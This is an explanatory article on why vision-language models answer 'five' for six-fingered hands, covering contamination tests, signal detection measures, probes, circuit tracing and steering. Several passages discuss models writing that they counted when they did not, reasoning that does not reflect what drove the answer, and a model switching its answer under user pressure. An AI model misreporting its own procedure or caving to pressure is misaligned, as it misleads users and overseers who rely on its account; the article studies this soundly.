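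The index needs a comparison for the hand, because models may favour "five" even when no hand is shown. *CountVideoBench* (2026) describes earlier research in which CLIP's predicted counts clustered on a few common numbers, whatever the objects were.

These invented figures show how the calculation works:

| True number of lines | "Five", lines alone | "Five", beside bread | "Five", beside a hand |
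|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 3% | 9% |
| 6 | 14% | 16% | 36% |
| 7 | 3% | 4% | 11% |
| 8 | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Average | 5% | 6% | 15% |

The index is 15 − 6 = 9 percentage points. A comparison with the lines alone would give 10 points, one of which comes from having any object there. With 200 pictures for each number of lines in each condition, the margin of error on the index would be about 3 points, so an index of 9 would be clear evidence of an effect. With 20 pictures, the margin would be about 9 points and the result could be chance.

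#### Ruling out clutter

The neutral object may not completely remove the effect of clutter, because a hand could be more distracting than bread. The effect of extra objects also varies between models. In *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting* (2025), models counted magenta circles among other shapes. The other shapes lowered accuracy by 49% for CoCa and 36% for LLaVA-OneVision, while InternVL3 did better with them than without.

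But clutter and contamination should produce different errors. Suppose a model shown six lines beside bread answers "five" 16% of the time and "seven" 15% of the time. If replacing the bread with a hand only makes counting harder, both answers should become more common, perhaps rising to 26% and 25%. If the hand biases the model toward five, only "five" should become more common.

A crowded picture might also make a model overlook lines, which would turn six into five but not into seven. The pictures with four lines control for this, because overlooking a line there would give "three". A rise in "five" would have to come from something else.

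#### Ruling out fingers read as lines

Fingers are long, thin and roughly parallel, so a model might mistake them for some of the lines. If it adds five fingers to six lines, it will answer "eleven", which is easy to spot. If it counts the fingers instead of the lines, it will answer "five", and the index will register a misunderstanding of the question as contamination.

Two more pictures would distinguish between these possibilities. One is a fist with its fingers hidden, which is still recognisably a hand. The other is a cut-up hand, with the five fingers scattered so that they no longer form a hand. Like the scrambled words in the study by Teker and colleagues, the second picture keeps the shapes but removes what they mean.

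| Object beside six lines | If the model counts fingers as lines | If recognising a hand suggests five |
|---|---|---|
| Open hand | More "five" or "eleven" | More "five" |
| Fist | No change | More "five" |
| Cut-up hand | More "five" or "eleven" | No change |

An open hand with six fingers would be less useful, because a model that counted the fingers instead of the lines might still answer "five", as models already do with six-fingered hands.

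#### Other numbers

If the effect is general, other familiar things should also shift the count towards numbers associated with them. A dog's head could suggest four legs, a ladybird six legs and an octopus eight arms. These legs and arms should be out of view so that the model can't count them by mistake. Each object should also appear beside a number of lines close to the number it suggests, because weak contamination could turn seven into eight but probably not four into eight. If the answer "four" becomes more common with the dog, "five" with the hand and "eight" with the octopus, a general preference for "five" can't explain the results.

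The best current models may count four to eight separate lines almost perfectly, in which case every index would be close to zero. For models whose answer probabilities are available, researchers could measure those instead. If the presence of a hand raised the probability of "five" from 0.1% to 1%, the model would still nearly always answer correctly, but the odds of "five" would have risen about tenfold.

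A model with an index of zero could still answer "five" for a six-fingered hand, because the question is about the hand itself and the expectation that hands have five fingers is enough to cause the error. A clearly positive index that survived the controls would be harder to explain in other ways, because the lines have no usual number and a failure to resolve the fingers would not stop the model from counting the lines.

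## The view that the model registers one number and reports another

The fourth explanation addresses why the model miscounts the hand's own fingers, which any effect the hand might have on the count of nearby lines can't explain. It holds that the picture causes the network's internal state to correctly represent six fingers, but the model still answers "five".

On this view, the network registers six fingers, and the error occurs when it turns that count into a word. This is easy to confuse with the view that expectation outweighs the image, on which evidence for a sixth finger enters the network but the prior outweighs it, so the network never registers six. Another question about the same picture might distinguish the two views. If the network has registered six, it should be able to use that number elsewhere, for example when the user asks whether an ordinary glove would fit the hand.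 If the prior outweighed the evidence earlier, the answer about the glove should be wrong as well. Asking about gloves hints that something is odd, so the test would need the same question about a five-fingered hand.

A wrong "five" could also come from a misunderstanding. *DecoyCount* (2026), a counting benchmark, points out that a model can perceive a scene and still choose an unintended interpretation. Some people don't count the thumb as a finger, and by their definition "five" is correct for the hand in AGI Friday's picture, which has five upright fingers and a thumb. Claude Fable can't have been using that definition, because it described four fingers and a thumb.

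### Three versions of the claim

In the simplest version of this view, the network represents six, but its last layers favour "five" because that word so often follows a question about fingers. The closest measurements come from text. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared what probes could read inside six open language models with what the models answered, before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. One task was to judge whether statements were true, including statements containing "not". Probes could read the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several raw models didn't use this information in their answers, and post-training corrected that. Another task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The probes again did much better than the answers, but this time post-training lowered the answers'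 sensitivity by 0.34 on average.

A language model can hold the right information and still answer wrongly, and training can push the answer either way. This may not be what happens with fingers, though. In the six-finger error that Yang and colleagues traced, the output score for "6" was no higher than the scores for "7" or "1". If the model had registered six fingers and a habitual "five" had narrowly overridden that count, "6" should have had the second-highest score.

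Another version is that the model treats the extra finger as a mistake in the picture and corrects it, much as a reader corrects a misprint. Chen and colleagues similarly describe a model smoothing away evidence that conflicts with common sense as if it were noise. But a model can recognise a flaw without correcting it. In AGI Friday's comments, Opus 5 compared the hand to an emoji, called the extra digit a classic flaw of AI-generated hands, and still answered six.

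Optical illusions give this version better support, since textbooks use them to teach that things are not as they look. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* altered 27 classic illusions so that the textbook answer was wrong. It also tested copies without the parts that create the illusion, such as the arrowheads in the Müller-Lyer figure. A model got credit only if it correctly answered both a question ("Are they the same?") and its reverse ("Are they different?"), so guessing would score about 25%.

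| GPT-5 | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| With the parts that create the illusion | 91.72% | 4.45% |
| Without them | 96.55% | 52.24% |

When the sizes or lengths had changed, GPT-5 gave the right pair of answers about half the time without those parts and almost never with them. So it can't be failing only because it can't resolve the change, and the paper concludes that memory overrides vision in GPT-5. But arrowheads might also disturb how the model measures the lines, as they do in people. The smallest Qwen2.5-VL showed the opposite pattern. Altering the illusions lowered its accuracy much less than altering the plain copies did. The paper attributes that to weak visual processing, so the same explanation may not fit every model.

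In the last version, the model misreports its procedure by writing that it counted when it did not. Reeves, who ran the AGI Friday trials, wondered at one point whether Claude sometimes zoomed in and got a real count and sometimes only pretended to. Such a false claim is compatible with any of the four explanations, because even a model that never resolved the sixth finger can write that it checked. The text of an answer reveals little about whether the model counted. Hong and Quan looked at answers that models made up about a blank picture even though the blank had changed the models' answer probabilities. In 80% of these answers, nothing in the wording indicated that the picture was blank.

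### How far the answers lean

Answers can't reveal an internal state directly, but their sensitivity shows how much information about the alteration reaches them, whatever their criterion. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives an example with two people who try to recognise faces they saw earlier. One correctly identifies 84% of the old faces and 84% of the new ones. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also calls half of the new ones old. Both have a sensitivity of 2.0, but the second person needs less evidence before saying "old" and so is right only 74% of the time overall, which makes their memory seem worse.

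Chen and colleagues don't report sensitivity or criterion for the yes/no counting questions in *CDH-Bench*, but both follow from their percentages. The calculation for gpt-5.4 and gemini-3.1-pro-preview extends to all eight models:

| Model | Right on altered pictures | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3.1-pro-preview | 96% | 2.9 | −0.3 |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview | 94% | 3.0 | 0.0 |
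| gemini-2.5-flash | 81% | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| doubao-seed-1.8 | 80% | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| qwen3.5-plus | 78% | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| kimi-k2.5 | 76% | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 65% | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| gpt-5.4 | 61% | 2.2 | 0.8 |

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same formulas to models that must decide when to act, and calls a positive criterion conservative. Here, a positive criterion means that the model needs more evidence than an unbiased one before it rejects the usual count.

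Kimi-k2.5's accuracy on altered pictures was 18 points lower than gemini-3.1-flash-lite's, yet the two models have the same sensitivity. Kimi-k2.5's sensitivity is uncertain, because it got only one normal picture wrong and a second error would have lowered the figure to 2.8. The gap of 0.7 in sensitivity between gpt-5.4 and gemini-3.1-pro could be chance, because with 100 pictures of each kind the margin of error on each model's sensitivity is about 0.6. Their criteria differ by 1.1, and the margin of error on the criterion is half as large, so the difference in lean is real.

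All eight values are high. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which uses the same measure for photographs of individual animals, describes 2.0 as strong and 3.0 as near the ceiling. The alterations evidently affected the answers of every model, including gpt-5.4. This gives some support to the view that models register more than they report. It doesn't prove that they registered the right number, because a chicken with six wings looks strange even to someone who hasn't counted them.

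Signal detection theory assumes that evidence comes in degrees, but Wixted notes that other theories treat it as all or nothing, and the same percentages also fit that view. Suppose gpt-5.4 clearly detects the alteration in 60% of the altered pictures and detects nothing in the rest, where it says "no" only 3% of the time, as it does with normal pictures. It would then answer correctly for 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.03, or about 61%, of the altered pictures. On this reading, gpt-5.4 misses 40% of the alterations and gives the sensible answer based on what it detected, without withholding anything.

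Confidence ratings could help decide between the two readings. In a pilot study, Laubrock asked four commercial models whether a person or an AI had written each of a set of chat messages, and how sure they were. None of them labelled more than 16% of the AI-written messages as AI. But for a randomly chosen pair of messages, one by an AI and one by a person, Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings ranked the AI's message as more likely to be AI-written 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt. The model could therefore tell the messages apart much better than its answers showed. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings ranked the pair correctly only 20% to 34% of the time, which is worse than chance and can't be produced by a bias towards one answer. If gpt-5.4 were less sure of "yes" for the six-fingered hands it gets wrong than for ordinary hands, that would be evidence against the all-or-nothing reading.

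### Why a lean doesn't locate the fault

A high criterion doesn't establish that gpt-5.4 perceives the alteration correctly and holds back from reporting it. Witt, Taylor and colleagues show why in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*. They simulated people judging whether a line in the Müller-Lyer illusion was long (7 cm) or short (5 cm). The simulated people answered "long" whenever a line seemed longer than 6 cm. Tails pointing outwards made every line seem about 0.8 cm longer, and tails pointing inwards made it seem shorter. The researchers changed only how long the lines seemed, but the formulas showed a change in criterion and none in sensitivity, because adding 0.8 cm to every line has the same effect on the answers as lowering the cutoff to 5.2 cm.

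The argument carries over to gpt-5.4. Put the evidence for an alteration on a scale where normal pictures average 0 and altered ones average 2.16, which is gpt-5.4's sensitivity to two decimal places. The midpoint is then 1.08, and a criterion of 0.80 puts the threshold for a "no" at 1.88. The following two models would give identical answers:

| | Misreporting | Misperceiving |
|---|---|---|
| Average evidence, normal pictures | 0 | −0.80 |
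| Average evidence, altered pictures | 2.16 | 1.36 |
| Evidence needed for a "no" | 1.88 | 1.08 |
| "No" to normal pictures | 3% | 3% |
| "No" to altered pictures | 61% | 61% |

A model that misreports has accurate evidence but needs too much of it before it reports an alteration. A model that misperceives keeps its threshold at the original midpoint, but recognising a familiar thing makes every picture register as more normal than it is. Perceptual errors would reduce sensitivity if they affected only the altered pictures, for example by suppressing the sixth finger, but they may affect ordinary hands too.

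The lean might also be a general tendency to agree, and reversing the question ("Does the chicken have 6 wings and not 2 wings?") would test for that. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* reversed its questions about illusions this way. GPT-5 gave opposite answers to the two questions 92.32% of the time, as it should, but both answers were wrong in 31.08% of all cases. Those errors can't come from a preference for the word "yes". Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same answer to both questions 46.82% of the time, so its answers to a single question reveal little.

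Wixted recommends avoiding the criterion by presenting both alternatives together and asking for a choice. For fingers, the model would see a five-fingered and a six-fingered hand side by side and be asked which has more fingers. The expectation of five applies to both hands, so it can't favour either. A model that reliably chose the six-fingered hand, but still answered "five" when asked about that hand alone, would have registered a difference that it did not report. The question should not be whether the hands are the same, because *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found that models fall back on "same" when they can't resolve a fine difference between two pictures.

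### A count made of finger names

Thinking models write out how they reached their answers, but this may not resolve these difficulties. Chen and colleagues print the reasoning of several Qwen3-VL models about the picture of a person whose right hand has six fingers. On the yes/no question, the 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning begins with a long passage on which hand is which. It then lists five fingers on the right hand (thumb, index, middle, ring and pinky), gives five for the left hand as well, and ends with the answer "yes".

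A list of finger names stops at five whatever the hand looks like, because English has only five common names for the fingers, so it isn't a real count even though it looks like one. The model produced the same list for the ordinary hand. To check the number, a model has to go through the fingers shown in the picture, as Opus 5 did when it described the upright fingers in AGI Friday's picture from left to right by height. The 4-, 8- and 30-billion-parameter models listed no fingers on the yes/no question and just stated that each hand had five.

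The models mention six fingers when they answer the multiple-choice question, probably because the answer options include six. The 30-billion-parameter model goes back and forth over whether one of the hands has six fingers, but this is weak evidence that it registered the right number, because the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models waver in the same way over the ordinary hands. When given the six-fingered picture, these two smaller models went through the finger names again, reported nothing unusual and suggested that the question might be a trick. A model that was deliberately correcting the count would describe an extra finger and then dismiss it as a flaw in the picture. None of the printed reasoning does this, although Chen and colleagues cut several of the examples short.

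### Whether written reasoning follows the picture

Researchers call a model's reasoning faithful if it reflects what determined the answer, even if it misdescribes the picture. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tested eight open models by removing one object, such as a backpack, from each of several thousand photographs. It measured how much the removal changed the probabilities of the possible answers, and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned the object.

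The explanations did not reliably mention an object more often when removing it made a larger difference, as faithful explanations would. Some left out objects whose removal changed the answer a lot, and others mentioned objects that hardly mattered. Explanations that the models wrote after answering matched the effects better than reasoning they wrote beforehand. The researchers asked for this reasoning in the prompt and switched off built-in thinking where they could, so the results may not hold for thinking models. The method would suit finger counting well, because researchers could edit out the sixth finger and see whether the answer and the reasoning change together.

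Some models also include visual steps in their reasoning, such as an enlarged part of the picture. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) found that altering these visual steps left the answers almost unchanged, while altering the written steps changed them considerably. The paper attributes this to training that rewards a model for including visual steps whether or not they are correct. A model that zooms in on a hand may therefore give an answer that doesn't depend on the enlarged view.

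What a model's reasoning leaves out is just as hard to interpret. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found that models rarely mention subtle biases from an image, even when trained to reason, and mention explicit hints in the text more often. The expectation that comes from recognising a hand is very subtle, so it may decide the answer even when the reasoning never mentions that hands normally have five fingers.

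The best evidence on false claims of counting comes from text. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examines 697 pieces of reasoning that ended in a wrong number. In 434 (62%), the number did not follow from the visible reasoning. Some described a count without carrying one out, and some confirmed a number that had appeared before any counting began. In another large group, the model counted its own copy of the sequence instead of the original. Qwen3-VL makes a similar error with its list of finger names, counting five words it has just written. The paper cautions that some companies show users only a summary of the reasoning, so a step missing from the text may have taken place.

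A correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning was sound either. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) reports that models can answer correctly after misdescribing an image and wrongly after describing it accurately. A model that describes the fingers in detail and then answers "six" may not have located them, so someone has to check the description against the picture.

### Arguing with a model about a hand

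Below AGI Friday's August 2026 post, Reeves described a long chat in which he kept asking about the six-fingered hand while switching between Claude models. Fable answered five at its highest, default and lowest effort levels. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 also answered five, and Sonnet repeated it when Reeves told it to count as if all the earlier answers had been wrong. He then told Haiku that it had been wrong every time, and Haiku answered six. When he returned to Fable, it answered five again and attributed the "six" to "caving". Haiku then went back to five.

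Haiku's "six" is poor evidence that it had registered six fingers, because once the user has ruled out five, six is an obvious next guess even for a model with no access to the picture. Fable's persistence is no more informative, since a model would stick to five if it relied on its prior or if its visual tokens really did encode five fingers. Fable could also have based its remark about caving on the chat text alone, which showed the user objecting and Haiku changing its answer. That explanation of Haiku's change may well have been right, even though Fable's count of the fingers was wrong.

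Such arguments would be more useful with a control in which the user insists that "five" is wrong for an ordinary hand. If the model switches to six as readily as it does for a six-fingered hand, the switch is a response to the user's pressure. If it switches only when there is a sixth finger, the picture must be contributing to the change.

The answer from Opus is more interesting, because Opus had been right every time in fresh windows. If Claude's visual tokens, like those of most current models, don't depend on later text, Opus had the same visual information in both situations, and the "fives" already in the chat probably changed how it used that information. This is the closest the exchange comes to showing a model that has the right information and reports the wrong number. But it is only one answer, and Reeves had set Opus to its highest effort level in the long chat and may not have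 done so in the fresh windows.

### The same dispute about human vision

Psychologists have long disputed whether knowledge and desires change what people see or only what they judge. If a walker with a heavy backpack overestimates how steep a hill is, the load may have changed how the hill looks to her, or only her estimate. Firestone and Scholl, in *Cognition does not affect perception*, reviewed hundreds of studies that report effects on perception itself and concluded that none provides compelling evidence. In their view, all of the studies fall into a handful of traps, such as mistaking a change in judgement for a change in perception.

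Many researchers disagree. Firestone (2019), in *Précis of “Cognition does not affect perception”*, quotes several who thought the opposite was settled, including one who wrote that the lines between perception and cognition were perhaps vanishing. Vinson, Abney and colleagues (2017), in *Perception, As You Make It*, were among those who replied to the original article. Some replies restated the evidence that cognition affects perception, while others warned against trying to separate such closely intertwined processes.

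Part of this dispute is easier to settle for a vision-language model. The encoder typically runs before the language model, so what the language model has learned about anatomy can't alter the encoder's output for a given picture. To that extent, Firestone and Scholl's position is true of the encoder by construction, though the encoder's own training pictures can also bias its output. Once the visual tokens enter the language model, every layer combines them with what the model has learned about hands, so no particular layer marks the end of perception and the start of judgement. Researchers can still choose a layer and measure how well its activity distinguishes six fingers from five.

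## What the network holds when it answers five

The four explanations differ on how far information about the sixth finger travels through the network. If the model never resolved the finger, the visual tokens should not encode it. If expectation outweighed the image, the visual tokens should encode the finger, but the answer position should still favour five. If the model misreports the count, the answer position should clearly encode six. Contamination would require a link from the hand to "five" that stays active when the question is about something else.

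### How a probe works

To build a probe for fingers, a researcher runs thousands of labelled pictures of hands through the model without changing the model's weights, and saves the vector *x* that a chosen layer produces for each picture. A simple statistical method, logistic regression, then finds a weight *w* for every number in the vector, and a constant *b*, so that

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

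tends to be positive for six-fingered hands and negative for five-fingered ones. The researcher tests the probe on pictures that played no part in its training. With equal numbers of each kind, accuracy near 100% means that the layer separates them well, and accuracy near 50% means that no weighted sum could be found that does.

High accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the difference. The probe learns its own weights, and the model may never combine the numbers in that way. A probe will also use any difference between the two sets of pictures, so if the six-fingered hands have wider palms, it may be measuring palm width. The information could also be present in a form that a weighted sum can't extract, so low accuracy doesn't rule it out. To find out whether the model uses a piece of information, a researcher has to change it and see whether the answer changes, as Che and colleagues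 did with dots.

### Four legs or five

The probe most relevant to six-fingered hands was about animals' legs. In an appendix to their paper, Vo and colleagues adapted a method that Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues had used on pairs of circles and line charts, and applied it to LLaVA-OneVision-S. This small open model combines SigLIP, an image encoder with 400 million parameters, and a language model with 500 million. Vo and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to make 6,594 pictures of mammals with four or five legs, and kept 696 for the final test.

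For each picture, they averaged the encoder's vectors into a single vector of 1,152 numbers and trained the probe to choose between four legs and five. They repeated this with the vectors from the projector and from the language model's last layer. For comparison, they used pictures of four or five plain rectangles, which have no usual number.

| Correct | Whole animals | Cropped to the legs | Rectangles |
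|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder | 95.26% | 95.98% | 99.42% |
| Probe after the projector | 91.24% | 93.39% | 98.41% |
| Probe on the last layer | 89.08% | 95.40% | 100.00% |
| The model's own answers | 49.71% | 41.95% | 65.52% |

The model answered "four" for 99.43% of the whole animals, so it was right about half the time only because about half of them had four legs. Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and that the language model overrides it with memorised knowledge, a conclusion that matches the first of the four explanations.

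The results on rectangles complicate that conclusion. At the last layer, the probe beat the model by 39 points on whole animals and by 34 on rectangles, where no memorised number could interfere. Much of the gap may therefore come from the small language model being bad at turning its input into a number. Cropping the animals suggests the same explanation. It reduced the share of "four" answers to 78.30%, but accuracy also fell because the model often replaced "four" with another wrong number.

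The comparison also favours the probe, which was trained on thousands of labelled examples of this exact choice and had only two possible answers. The model had no such training and could answer with any number.

It's also uncertain what the probe detected. If the four-legged pictures were Gemini's original drawings and the five-legged ones were edited copies, the probe could have picked up traces of the editing. Even without such traces, an extra leg increases the amount of leg in the average of the patches, and the probe could respond to that rather than to the number of legs. Two more sets of pictures would help rule out these explanations: four-legged animals that Gemini had edited in some other way, and four-legged animals with thicker legs.

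Finally, the probe averaged over many positions, while the model produces its first word from the answer position alone. Information in the last layer's visual tokens can't affect that word, since no later layer is left to move it. Finding information about the extra leg there shows that it remained available in earlier layers, where attention heads could have passed it on, but not that the network ever computed "five legs" and then output "four". The result therefore gives little support to the fourth explanation.

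### Redrawing the animal

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, avoided some of these problems by turning the models' internal vectors back into pictures. They left three open models unchanged, took the visual tokens from each model's last layer, and trained an image generator to redraw the original picture from those tokens. The generator was trained only on ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs, so any bias it learned about dogs would favour four legs.

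They then gave the models the altered animals from VLMBias. All three models had near-zero accuracy when asked to count the legs. Two people looked at the redrawn animals and counted the legs in those:

| Model | Redrawn with the altered number of legs | Redrawn with the usual number |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 97.8% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.4% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 97.8% | 2.2% |

The set has 91 animals, so these figures correspond to 89, 85 and 89 correct drawings. Traces left by editing the pictures could hardly make a generator draw a fifth leg in the right place. For these models and pictures, the result is strong evidence that the encoder retains information about the extra leg.

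The network could redraw every leg from its visual tokens without counting the legs, just as a photocopier reproduces a six-fingered hand without representing the number six. The redrawn pictures also lose fine texture. A leg is a large part of an animal, but a finger in an ordinary photograph may be closer to the kind of detail that disappears.

### Visual information that models don't use

Counting isn't the only task on which an encoder contains more than the model's answers reveal. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared three things on six visual tasks: the encoder's output read directly, the complete model's answers, and its answers when the picture was blank. These are the results for a model built on a version of SigLIP:

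| Task | Encoder read directly | Complete model | Complete model, blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which object is closer to the camera | 84.0% | 66.3% | 61.2% |
| Same spot in a new light or from a new angle | 63.2% | 24.6% | 24.0% |
| Same part on a similar object | 39.1% | 30.4% | 31.5% |
| Part with the same function | 24.8% | 14.7% | 16.0% |
| Closest match in art style | 74.4% | 42.7% | 42.8% |
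| Odd object out | 58.7% | 32.0% | 30.7% |

On three of the tasks, the model did slightly worse with the picture than without it. Only the first task needed a trained probe. For the other five, Fu and colleagues compared the encoder's vectors directly, for example by choosing the marked spot whose vector was most similar to the original's. The encoder's advantage on those tasks therefore can't come from a probe that learned the task.

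They also found that the visual information mostly survived the projector and the language model's layers. Training only the language model usually helped more than training any other single component with the same number of adjustable parameters. This favours the view that the language model leaves available information unused. But none of the tasks involved counting, and the models are at least two years old.

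Later studies of other tasks agree. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) used probes and interventions on models reading charts. The encoders represented the positions of data points well, so the paper places a main bottleneck in the hand-off from vision to language. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) tested how well models judge the slant of a textured surface. A probe on the visual tokens accounted for 98.8% of the variation in one measure of slant, compared with 3.1% for the raw patches. The encoder had therefore computed the slant, and the paper traces the models' errors to the point where language takes over.

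The information may not last through all the language model's layers. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) measured how well the visual tokens separate the objects in a scene. The separation improved over the first two thirds of the layers and then dropped steeply. If the same happens to the boundaries between fingers, the later layers would contain less information about them, even though the legs in Li's experiment were still clear enough to redraw from the last layer.

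### How circuit tracing works

A probe tests only for something the researcher has already thought of. Circuit tracing starts from the answer and works backwards to the internal signals that produced it. Yang and colleagues adapted the method from text-only models to Gemma 3 4B.

The numbers inside a network are hard to interpret because each one tends to respond to many unrelated things. Every layer of the language model contains a block called an MLP, which processes each position separately. The researchers trained a substitute for each MLP, called a transcoder. A transcoder takes the same input *x* and tries to reproduce the MLP's output, but it first has to express the input as a list of features:

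features = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*), keeping only the 48 largest

The transcoder learns *W* and *b*, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. The list has far more entries than the 2,560 numbers in *x*, but few can be active at once, so each feature tends to stand for one recognisable thing. To find out what a feature represents, the researchers collect the pictures and texts that activate it most. They found one feature that responds to objects in groups of three.

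The next step is an attribution graph, a map of how the features influenced one another on a single picture and prompt. The researchers fix the attention patterns at the values they had for that input, along with everything else that would make the calculation non-linear. The influence of one feature on another is then a multiplication:

contribution = activation of the first feature × weight of its connection to the second

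For example, suppose a "hand" feature has an activation of 4, a "group of objects" feature has an activation of 1, and both connect to a "five" feature with a weight of 0.5. The hand contributes 2 and the group contributes 0.5, so 80% of the support for "five" comes from the hand. The full graph runs from the visual tokens and words through the features to the possible answers. The researchers remove the weakest connections, then manually group the remaining features by meaning. This simplified map is called a circuit.

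The researchers tested whether a circuit affects the answer by intervening on it, which means setting some of its features to new values and letting the rest of the network run. In one test, they gave the model a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet". When they turned down the visual features for Mars and turned up those for Earth, the output changed to words related to Earth.

### The six-finger circuit

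Yang and colleagues traced one miscount, in which the model was shown a hand with six fingers and completed the prompt "The number of fingers in the image is" with "5". The graph contained a direct path from the visual tokens to features for the number five, and from there to the answer. The path depended on a visual feature that combines the appearance of a hand with the number five. It did not go through the word "hand", although the researchers had expected it to.

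The researchers found no feature for the number six, or for six objects, anywhere in the graph. The score for "6" as an answer was no higher than the scores for unrelated digits such as 7 and 1. The model can represent some small counts, since a feature for groups of three appeared when it solved an addition problem in a picture. Because nothing similar appeared for the hand, the researchers suspect that the encoder did not properly encode the number of fingers.

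The graph also contained features for the number two, which the hand seemed to activate. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because hands come in pairs. If so, recognising a hand activated a number irrelevant to the question. This is the first step that contamination requires, but it did not determine the answer here. Tracing the model on a picture of a hand beside some lines, with a question about the lines, would show whether the path from "hand" to "five" stays active.

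According to the paper's main text, stronger signals suppress the "6", which would support the first explanation. But its appendix reports that there is no feature for six, which fits the second explanation better. Turning off the hand features could help to decide between them. If "6" then rises above "7" and "1", evidence for six was there all along. Yang and colleagues report interventions on other circuits but not on this one.

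Even the absence of a feature for six is uncertain evidence. The method traces backwards from the most likely answers, adding answers until they cover 95% of the probability, up to ten answers. If "5" alone reached 95%, a feature that only raised the score for "6" would have no path in the graph. The transcoders also reproduce the MLPs imperfectly. The graph includes the difference as an error term that nobody can interpret, and a signal for six could be hidden in it. Or the transcoders may have learned no feature for six because their training pictures contained too few clear groups of six.

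The finding comes from one picture and one model with four billion parameters. The researchers grouped the features by hand, and working out what the features in one graph represent took about 20 hours on a powerful graphics processor. The paper doesn't include a matching graph for a five-fingered hand, so it's hard to tell which parts of the circuit are specific to the error and which also appear whenever Gemma 3 answers correctly about a normal hand.

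### Legs, fingers and the meaning of "encoded"

Taken at face value, the probe places the fault in the language model, while the missing feature for six suggests that the encoder is at fault. The two results are easier to reconcile than they seem, because they differ in almost every respect:

| | Leg probe | Six-finger circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Model | LLaVA-OneVision-S | Gemma 3 4B |
| Evidence | 696 test pictures | One picture |
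| Part examined | Encoder, projector and last layer | Language model |
| What it looked for | Any difference between four and five legs | Features that led to the answer |

Differences between the pictures could explain part of the disagreement. An extra leg is large and usually has some space around it, whereas a sixth finger can share a visual token with its neighbour in Gemma 3, so an encoder could preserve the leg but lose the finger. Gemma-4-E2B, a later relative of Gemma 3, kept the altered number of legs in 89 of 91 pictures of the redrawn animals, which makes it less likely that the encoders in this family lose extra body parts in general.

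The two methods also set different standards for what counts as present. A probe succeeds if altered and normal pictures differ in any consistent way, while a feature for six requires the network to have turned what is in the picture into a number. Both results would follow if the visual tokens contain the shape of the extra part but the language model never counts it. This would combine parts of the first two explanations. The encoder would resolve the detail, but the model would give the usual number for the animal or hand it recognised because it had no correct count to outweigh the prior.

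A single experiment could test this directly by using one model and pictures of hands with four to seven fingers, and training probes on the encoder, the visual tokens and the answer position. To check that the probes respond to number rather than oddity, the researchers could train them on rows of plain bars and test them on hands. If such a probe detected six in the visual tokens but not at the answer position, the language model would have failed to extract or pass on the count. If it also detected six at the answer position, and changing that signal changed the answer, that would be the first good evidence for the fourth explanation.

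### When the picture and stored knowledge disagree

Researchers have studied conflicts between image and memory in more detail for colour, where models usually follow the image. Golovanevsky and colleagues tracked these conflicts with early decoding, a method that treats a middle layer's internal vector as though it came from the last layer and reads off the most likely words. They showed models a blue strawberry, for example, and asked either what colour "this" strawberry was or what colour "most" strawberries were.

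When the question was about "this" strawberry, the models clearly favoured the picture's colour by the middle layers, though the usual colour gained slightly in later layers. When it was about "most" strawberries, they often favoured the usual colour until late in the network, then switched to the picture's colour. The three models answered the "most" question correctly for only 38–47% of the recoloured objects, compared with 84–87% when the picture showed the usual colour. So a picture can override stored knowledge even when answering requires that knowledge, the reverse of what happens with fingers.

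*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) traces the usual answer to a small set of attention heads, most of them late in the network. In three model families, the image determined the answer by default, and stored knowledge overrode it only through these heads, which made up 2.5–4.8% of the total. Some of them control the flow of information, and others write the usual answer directly. The main experiments used colours, but the same heads were also involved when objects had other odd features, such as the wrong shape.

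Such heads seem to have a specialised role. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) identified heads that favour the image when it conflicts with stored knowledge, and blocked their attention to the image. The models still detected whether an object was present in an ordinary photograph just as accurately. Removing the image altogether reduced their accuracy to chance, so the test did depend on vision.

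These studies support the first explanation for conflicts over colour. If finger counting works the same way, switching off the heads that bring in the usual answer should make the model answer "six". If it gave a mixture of four, six and seven instead, that would mean the network had no reliable count for the heads to override.

Checking whether a model attends to the right place can't replace that test, because *Seeing but Not Believing* found such attention even when models described things that weren't in the picture or refused to answer.

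### Steering towards the picture

Steering changes the balance between image and memory without retraining the model. Golovanevsky and colleagues ran each picture with the "this" question and the "most" question, and averaged the difference between the two internal vectors over many pictures:

steering vector = average of (vector for "this" − vector for "most")

Adding this to the vector at the last position of the prompt moves the model towards what is in the picture, and subtracting it moves the model towards general knowledge. They applied it to questions that the models had got wrong:

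| Average of three models | Answers switched to the picture | Answers switched to general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 92.5% | 53.4% |
| Size | 74.6% | 41.7% |

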